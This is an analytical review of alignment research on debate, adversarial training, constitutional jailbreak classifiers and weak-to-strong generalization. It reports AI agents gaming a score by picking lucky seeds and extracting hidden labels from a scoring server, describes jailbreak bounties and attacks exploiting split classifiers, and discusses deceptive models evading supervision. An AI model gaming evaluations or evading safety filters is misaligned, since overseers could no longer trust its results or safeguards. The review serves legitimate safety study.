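In the first experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a picture of a handwritten digit. Both debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Each debater chose its pixels with a search program that tried many possible sequences, and neither was a trained model.

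The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the six pixels were chosen in a debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. These gains came even though an opponent trying to mislead the judge chose half the pixels in each debate.

But pixels are an unusual kind of argument, because a debater could choose a misleading one but could not lie about what it showed. The judge's only disadvantage was that it saw less of the picture. Debate between future AI systems and people would have to handle arguments that a person can read in full and still fail to evaluate.

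In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell proposed testing debate with people in place of models, because language models were still too weak to debate well. Knowledgeable debaters would argue before a judge who knew less, and researchers could see whether the judge tended to choose the true answer.

### Arguments with a flaw somewhere

Beth Barnes reported what she called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), published the same month Soares declared MIRI's project a failure. In debates between people, a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looked plausible. The honest debater could be sure that the argument contained an error without being able to locate it.

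Suppose a dishonest debater makes such an argument in 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the chance of picking the flawed one is 0.1%. The honest debater could instead tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could raise the same objection to a long argument that is entirely sound, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart. The complexity-theory analogy had avoided this problem by assuming optimal play, which would find the flaw.

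Experiments on reading comprehension were also discouraging at first. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, though extracts that people chose from the passage did help. In case a single exchange was too little debate to make a difference, the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but accuracy still didn't improve.

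### Better debaters, mixed results

Longer debates between skilled people gave more favorable results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with a debate and 60% unaided. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. That was encouraging because a method that worked only with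 unskilled debaters would be useless for supervising very capable ones.

In these wins, as in the pixel game, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and they could show the judge pieces of it that were certainly real. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps without that advantage. They added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant a side at random. Compared with the simplest baseline, in which the judge answers alone, debate clearly helped when the judge could not see the text, but the results were mixed on the other tasks.

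For a future system whose reasoning people can read but can't follow, a gap in ability between judge and debaters is more relevant than a gap in information. The pixel experiment was uninformative about gaps in ability, and the 2024 tests didn't settle the question. The prediction about debate held up well for judges who see less than the debaters do, but only after two null results and some changes to the method.

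The 2018 proposal called for using reinforcement learning to train models to debate, but all these debaters were either people or models without that training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael came closer in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by training a model on debates against copies of itself. Judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. Their accuracy did not improve in this way when models were trained to persuade them without an opponent.

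### Repairing the theory

Meanwhile, the theorists had revisited the assumption of optimal play. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar with vastly more. These protocols dealt with the problem of the impossible search, but not with arguments whose flaw nobody can locate.

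The same three researchers took up that problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each one but does not have to find the mistake. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

The example with 1,000 steps shows why this helps. The estimator can treat the steps as independent and give each a 99.9% probability of being right. The probability that all 1,000 are right is then $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that some particular estimate is too low, and a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably do that.

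The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover, whose sound argument would also drop to 37% if the estimator lowered the probability of every step by a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee therefore requires stability, which roughly means that the honest side has an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. It is still unclear whether the important questions in AI safety have stable arguments, and finding out will probably take experiments.

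Debate has also acquired a government sponsor. Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on its risks. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the institute asked what it would take to argue from debate training that a system is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The argument needs four claims, each of which could fail:

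- the agent has become good at the debate game
- being good at debate means that it is mostly honest
- it does not become much less honest once in use
- its setting can tolerate some errors

The second claim restates the old bet, and the sketch treats it as a research problem. The institute's backing is weak evidence that the bet is sound, because its chief scientist by then was the person who first proposed debate. But the institute set out which results are needed and which are missing, so other researchers can tell what would count as progress.

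### Theory of impact or traction?

These two histories bear on a broader dispute about how to choose research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has withdrawn from basic work on sparse autoencoders, holds that researchers easily fool themselves and need tasks with objective feedback to tell whether they are making progress. On this view, a bet is bad if it can succeed only in the distant future and produces no measurable results before then, however good the argument for it.

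The reply that invoked Newton and Darwin against its 2025 essay objects to all planning of this kind, including the preference for work that produces results within ten years. It counts MIRI among the few who at least tried to understand intelligence at a fundamental level. Others answer that most progress is incremental, so a field that can reduce risk in small steps should usually do so.

MIRI had a detailed theory of impact. Researchers would become less confused, the new concepts would lead to optimization methods that people could align, and AI developers would adopt them before it was too late. But MIRI had no evidence that the first step was happening beyond the researchers' own sense of progress, and researchers can feel less confused nearly as often in a programme that is heading nowhere as in a good one. The case therefore supports the demand for feedback and shows that a theory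 of impact is no substitute for it.

One failure in three years by a team of about 20 is limited evidence against the hope for sudden breakthroughs. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement points out that perhaps 10 to 20 people have ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual progress is often invisible from outside until it suddenly succeeds. But the great discoveries are a selected sample. Research programmes that felt just as profound to the people in them and led nowhere are forgotten, and without a count of those we can't estimate the odds of success from the discoveries.

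The historical examples also conflate working without a theory of impact with working without empirical feedback. Newton may have had no idea what mechanics would be good for, but he could check it against decades of precise observations of the planets, and Darwin had specimens. Soares himself compared MIRI's notes to the journals of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism James Clerk Maxwell later put into equations, and those journals are full of laboratory experiments. All three could do without a theory of impact because observations or experiments repeatedly exposed their mistakes.

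Debate had a theory of impact and could be shown to be wrong. A strict demand for traction would have ended work on it in 2022, after the obfuscated arguments problem and two null results, and that would probably have been a mistake. Its setbacks were specific and public, so researchers could respond to them. Parrish and colleagues could reasonably blame the format, later teams could change it, and a theorist could read about an argument with a hidden flaw and look for a protocol that withstands it. This is a much better position for a struggling bet than MIRI's in 2020, even though neither had many practical results.

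Secrecy doesn't have to rule out such checks. Open Philanthropy had already found one respected outsider to review logical induction, and that review persuaded it more than any of MIRI's other work had. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a confidential review of the 2017 programme before tripling its annual support. The note on the 2019 grant mentions the committee but no such review.

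## Adversarially trained safety classifiers

MIRI and the inventors of debate were preparing for AI systems that did not exist yet. Redwood Research had a similar worry, but in 2021 it chose a problem it could test on existing models. It wanted to build a filter using adversarial training, in which attackers look for inputs on which the filter fails, researchers add those inputs to the training data with the correct labels, and the attackers try again. The filter turned out much weaker than Redwood had hoped. A few years later, Anthropic used the same idea to build filters for its commercial models.

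### A story without injuries

Most alignment experiments, including the early ones on human feedback, measure a system's average performance. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is about situations where a single failure could be catastrophic. Paul Christiano proposed the project, and Daniel Ziegler had earlier been first author of OpenAI's study of the summarisers that learned to copy.

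The researchers imagined developers who can recognise a catastrophic output when they examine it. People might check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but they could not check the hundreds of millions that a system might produce once in use, so a filter trained on their judgements would have to check those instead.

The experiment used an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add one more without introducing an injury to any character. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters proposed a sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored how likely the sentence was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again.

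Redwood aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. The team never set a specific number, but it wanted a failure rate so low that reaching it would require new techniques. Other researchers could then have tried those techniques on more dangerous problems.

The original classifier learned from 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled. Three rounds of attack followed, with retraining after each:

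- Contractors wrote injuries by hand that the classifier scored below 5%, which added about 1,500 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, which added about 12,500.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which added about 4,900.

Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final version. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. To measure reliability on ordinary inputs, the team collected another 100,033 snippets. The final classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury.

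### What the doubling was worth

The original classifier, which was trained without any attacks, also missed two. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs because a simple baseline already performed well on them. The team set a very low threshold, so a score of 0.18% was enough to reject a sentence. At that setting, the final classifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but this mattered little because the system could always generate another. Human raters preferred the filtered continuations 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

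Failures had become so rare that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Redwood estimated that finding one by random sampling would take 30,000 labels and about $10,000. Its first announcement compared this with the $8 it cost to find a failure using the tool, and called the attack about 1,000 times cheaper. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. When Redwood compared contractors with and without the tool, those with it were only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

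The doubling in attackers' time was a real but small gain. Another reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Getting from 26 minutes to nearly 900 hours would take eleven more doublings.

The gain also applied mostly to mild failures. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases that only implied an injury. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

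Redwood suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise features of its attackers' writing, which would slow those attackers without making it much safer against anyone else. It also did poorly on those attackers' examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as harmless, although contractors had labelled most of that set as injurious.

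The time attackers took misled people about the classifier's robustness. Redwood acknowledged this within months, writing that the tone of its announcement had been too positive, that it regretted giving a misleading impression, and that the project had produced much less progress on alignment than it had hoped. It did not conclude that adversarial training fails in general, because its own choices could explain the result. The models were small, the examples were borderline, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. That reasoning seems right, and it leaves open whether adversarial training works in general.

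The task was also a poor stand-in for a capable system that does harm on purpose. A classifier could let an injury through because it had misunderstood the sentence. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little about deliberate harm from the improvement. Redwood decided that future tasks should involve failures that only a competent model could commit. It moved first to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, which gave much faster feedback than contractors did. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood published work on AI control, which looks for ways to stay safe even if a model deliberately tries to subvert its safeguards.

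### Training data from written rules

Anthropic focused on a more specific attacker, a non-expert seeking help with weapons. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes get past this training with a specially designed prompt, known as a jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. They reasoned that a non-expert would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and could not tell when an answer was wrong, so an occasional leak would help much less than a method that worked nearly every time.

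This standard is easier to meet than Redwood's, under which a single injurious sentence was a catastrophe. Anthropic's filter could let some harmful answers through and still succeed.

Researchers generate the training data from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and restricted content. For chemistry, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers to them. This material is then translated, paraphrased, and rewritten in the style of known attacks. Researchers also give a model descriptions of known attack techniques and ask it to invent new ones. They add a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers learn not to flag it.

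One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the answer while the model is still writing it, and can stop it partway through.

Redwood had spent months collecting attacks from contractors, whereas Sharma and colleagues could respond to a weakness by generating new training data instead of collecting it by hand. They had also tried training the main model to resist attacks that had worked, but in early experiments this resistance did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

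### Attackers with prizes

The first test was a bounty programme with ten forbidden questions and up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and none had fully detailed answers to more than five.

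The prototype survived the bounty programme, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refused everything would also have survived. Redwood's strict threshold had the same problem, but here each mistake would turn away a customer.

The team therefore built a second version with a longer list of permitted content, classifiers built from a smaller model, and thresholds chosen to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. In an automated test with chemical-weapons questions, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's ordinary safety training and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably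 for people asking innocent questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

Training contributed to this success beyond the base model's general ability. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they simply instructed to act as the filter. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, cost less to run, and added fewer refusals. A better base model may also have helped, since larger classifiers were more robust and Redwood's was tiny by comparison.

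Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of a public challenge held in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so over the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

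In the automated test, no single way of transforming a question had unlocked all ten answers, which suggested protection against universal jailbreaks. The challenge showed that this protection was limited, although skilled people still needed most of a week to defeat it. Anthropic pointed out that participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could not do, and that the company had left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than a week and would have no reason to report a success.

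### From Claude Opus 4 to a cheaper filter

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 precautions. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these aim to make a model harder to steal and harder to use for catastrophic harm. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but its policy also required them for any model it could not show to be safely below the danger threshold. Anthropic used classifiers to block harmful exchanges in real time and, separately, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreak attempts. It exempted some users from the blocking.

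In further testing, researchers found attacks that exploited the use of two separate classifiers, neither of which saw the prompt and the answer together. Some of these attacks also made the model less capable. One lowered its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. This difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that did less damage.

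Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. It took 50% more compute to run than the older design, so they screened exchanges with a less compute-intensive classifier first and passed on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, a linear probe does the initial screening. It adds almost no compute because it reuses numbers the model has already computed.

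The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the answers it got to more than five of eight questions were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost relative to older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
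| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for a large fall in cost is convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

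The gain in robustness is harder to establish. If the final system were as vulnerable as the one in the row above it, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts and would have a 48% chance of finding no more than one. If it were as vulnerable as the older design, they would still have about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. These figures assume that attempts were independent, but many came from the same people, and the team changed the questions and the bounties between tests, so the real uncertainty is greater.

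Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design in the table, which the team rebuilt for the comparison, refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system improved on that by about a third, though it refused slightly more than the version without the probe. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs a system alongside the live service.

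Participants in the final bounty programme spent about 1,736 hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak. This is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody in the programme had found one for the preceding version either, yet experts outside it did. Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why Anthropic could use its filter

Redwood never had, or planned to build, a product that needed an injury filter. Anthropic did need a filter, because its own policy committed it to stronger safeguards on models that might help people make weapons. Its decision to deploy one partly reflects that need, so it is only partial evidence of how good the filter was.

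Still, having to serve paying customers improved the research. A strict threshold couldn't mask the filter's weaknesses, because customers would notice the false alarms. A reader of Redwood's announcement had advised the team to choose tasks where both false alarms and misses matter, since differences between classifiers would be easier to measure. Redwood's team replied that such a task might have been wise for the injury project. In Anthropic's task, both errors mattered from the start, and after the prototype its team could say how much protection the filter gave and what the trade-offs were.

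Attackers also had better incentives. Redwood's contractors had little reason to look for the worst failures, whereas Anthropic's bounties rose with the number of dangerous questions an attack could answer, which is much closer to the harm Anthropic feared. However, Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers in the first programme satisfied the grading system but were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers.

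Together, these tests are good evidence that the classifiers make current models harder to misuse. The results predicted usefulness for that purpose, and the tests also measured the drawbacks and compared the classifiers with a simple baseline.

It is less clear how much safer the classifiers make people. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a chain of steps, and assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each one. For a project of 20 steps, the chance of getting all 20 is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. They call the model illustrative, and it is probably too optimistic, because an attacker who fails on one question can try other methods of attack or look up the missing step elsewhere. The tests also covered only set questions put to a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about models that act on a user's behalf over long periods.

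Anthropic's tests also leave open the question that Redwood began with. Redwood's researchers were worried about an AI system that causes a catastrophe itself, perhaps by behaving well until some rare situation arises. In Anthropic's tests, the attackers were people trying to exploit the model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could adapt the classifiers to misaligned models, but a capable model trying to evade a filter could be a very different opponent from a human attacker.

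## Weak-to-strong generalization

Anthropic's classifiers depend on people's ability to recognize harmful answers. People supervising an AI system that knows far more than they do could misjudge many of its answers. In December 2023 OpenAI researchers proposed a way to study this problem with existing models. A small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the more capable system, and the large model trains on the small one's flawed labels. If the large model becomes more accurate than the small one, the researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They presented their evidence as curves showing how this effect changes with model size.

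### A pledge made before the results

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the team behind this work in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years, and called the team its chief basic research bet. The team aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

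The case for the pledge was mostly theoretical and started from the problem debate was meant to solve. OpenAI cited promising preliminary experiments, increasingly useful metrics and the chance to study many of the problems on existing models as grounds for optimism. It gave no results for weak-to-strong training. The weak-to-strong curves came five months later, so they can't have been the public justification for the pledge.

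OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) presented experimental results and announced a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers. The results supported only part of the programme, because OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* also invited proposals on interpretability and other ways of supervising capable models. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. A commenter under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, rather than OpenAI.

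The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. According to half a dozen sources in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), the team never received anything close to the promised compute, and the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

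The team's end is therefore weak evidence about whether its idea was good, but it does mean that most later testing happened elsewhere.

### A small model teaches a large one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used models from the GPT-4 family that were trained only to predict text. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

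They began by training a small model on a task with correct labels, and its accuracy on new examples is the weak performance. The small model then labelled a fresh set of examples, mistakes included, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

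If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 75%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

A large model might learn to do a task better than its teacher, rather than just copy the teacher's labels, because it has already learned a great deal from its original training text. For example, it may already be able to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. Labels that are right most of the time could then be enough to identify the task.

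Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the gap was. A student that scores 79.5% when its teacher scores 78% and the ceiling is 80% also has a PGR of 75%, despite gaining only 1.5 points. A more serious problem is that calculating PGR requires correct labels, which people won't have for work they cannot evaluate, so it can be measured only in the stand-in.

### Three tasks, three slopes

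Burns and colleagues tested models on three kinds of task. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into questions with two possible answers. They asked models for the best first move in chess puzzles. They also trained reward models to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by widely varying amounts. The most relevant comparison for the future is between larger and smaller students of the same teacher, since people's abilities will stay roughly fixed while models improve.

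| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | no clear improvement |

Extrapolating the first row suggests that supervision gets easier as models improve. The second row suggests the opposite.

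The researchers then tried to stop students from learning their teachers' mistakes. The most successful method was a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the teacher disagrees. If the student is fairly sure that an answer is "yes" and the weak label is "no", ordinary training moves it towards "no", and the extra term counteracts this. On the language datasets, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

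Chess results improved when the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, until the chain reached the largest. This made little difference on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Reward modelling improved when the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without people's preferences, which added 10 to 20 points of PGR. They could reach 30 to 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but they needed correct labels to find that moment and called the method cheating.

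Students of much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teachers' errors, even before finishing one pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping training at the right time would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points.

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, prompting the student with five examples labeled by the teacher and doing no training. For the largest students, this matched or beat plain training on weak labels. Training with the confidence loss was generally better still, so the confidence loss did beat a reasonable baseline on language tasks. They held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing the methods, so they could not have tuned the confidence loss to those.

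OpenAI's announcement led with the claim that a model at the level of GPT-2 could draw out most of GPT-4's capabilities. That was true of language tasks, the most favourable of the three kinds of task tested. Further down, OpenAI acknowledged that the confidence method still didn't work on ChatGPT preference data, which was the closest to what the company used to align its products.

### Where the stand-in differs

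Burns and colleagues described two ways in which their results could be too optimistic. The first is that a future model may imitate human mistakes. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then train it on their own judgements, it may learn to reproduce those judgements, including the mistakes, instead of using its own knowledge as they intended. The students in the experiment had no such familiarity with the small language models that taught them. Larger students agreed less often with their teachers' errors, but this is encouraging only if it carries over to human errors.

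A contributor to the Alignment Forum discussion of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* argued that if correcting a teacher's systematic mistakes depends on the student's own tendencies, a student that gets better at learning what the teacher does will perform worse. Performance that improves across today's models could therefore decline in later ones.

The second difference is that GPT-4's training data probably included text resembling the test questions, along with good human answers, while a superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text. That knowledge could be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers took a vision model pretrained without labels and trained it on labels produced by AlexNet, an old image classifier. The vision model still did much better than AlexNet.

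The experiment also did not test supervision of a deceptive model. The large models made mistakes, but nothing suggests that they were trying to mislead anyone. OpenAI had noted in its July announcement that current methods may depend on models being unable to detect and undermine their supervision. A high PGR on sentiment analysis is no evidence of how a student would behave if it knew the right answer and had a reason to hide it.

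### Why students beat their teachers

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, replicated the basic effect on similar tasks. Using models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, it observed weak-to-strong generalization consistently across 21 language datasets. Its attempts to improve on plain training mostly failed. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent gain, which is much weaker than a jump from 25% to nearly 80%. However, Burns and colleagues had found that the confidence loss helped mainly when the student was far more capable than the teacher, and EleutherAI tested a much narrower range of models.

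Theorists have since tried to explain the effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and end up at 75%. It proposes that the student combines its own broader knowledge with what the teacher learned from training on the task. If so, the effect should weaken when teacher and student share blind spots.

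*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves for one setting that the gain is at least as large as the disagreement, under certain assumptions. This could be valuable because researchers can measure disagreement without correct labels. But a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes. The proof's assumptions rule this out, and they would be hard to verify for a model that nobody can check.

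Theory also accounts for the students that improved and then got worse. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) models a student that brings a difficult skill from its original training, learns an easier one from the teacher, and can forget the difficult skill if training goes on too long. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) derives a curve in which the student's performance rises at first and then levels off at a limit set by the teacher's bias. More data and training wouldn't remove that limit, so early improvement can be a poor guide to how much the student will eventually improve.

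### Nine agents and one score

Researchers at Anthropic returned to the idea in 2026, in a form close to the 2023 team's original goal of automating alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising PGR. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this paper and the 2023 one. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. A remote server held the correct labels and returned the PGR of each attempt.

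The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

That isn't a fair comparison of people and machines, because the agents could invent new methods and had far more working time. They could also submit as many attempts as they liked, and the researchers concede that the test set had in effect become part of development. Suppose that teacher and ceiling are 10 points apart and that a method's accuracy varies by about 1 point between training runs. The luckiest of 100 runs would score about 2.5 points above the average, which would add 25 points of PGR with no improvement in the method. These numbers are invented, but some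 agents did exploit luck this way by training with many random seeds, picking the best model and using it to train the next generation.

Other agents avoided the problem altogether:

- On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether PGR went up.

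None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that used them. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much unless the limit was extremely tight, because the agents used each submission more carefully.

Tasks that the agents hadn't optimised for are a better test of the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, where the human-tuned methods achieved about half as much. The second reached 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. So at least one method's gains came from something more general than a quirk of the original dataset.

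The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 78%, well below the best. They suspect that their way of asking the model which answer it preferred was too crude. Because the team tried only one method once, the result is weak evidence against the whole approach, but it is decent evidence that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a useful result on a large one.

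Anthropic chose the problem partly because PGR gives it a single objective score, and acknowledges that most alignment problems don't have one. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could later train agents to judge research that has no objective score. Anthropic has since moved its agents to other targets. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trains models to do better on public benchmarks of problems such as deception. This is closer to a practical safety task, but it tests automated research more than it tests weak supervision.

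### Curves with an opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also drew curves against model capability, but theirs estimate how often supervision fails. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to catch an opponent that is trying to get past it. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, and the guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the guard's rating $E_G$ and the opponent's rating $E_H$:

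$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. The researchers rated each model separately as guard and opponent, then plotted both ratings against its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

The slopes differed between games, as they had in 2023. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hidden flaws in computer programs, capability helped the attacker more than the guard because stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect, which makes the result less alarming than the curve suggests.

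The team then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which in turn supervised an even stronger one. The same idea had helped with chess puzzles. The whole chain fails if any link fails, so each added link adds another way for it to fail.

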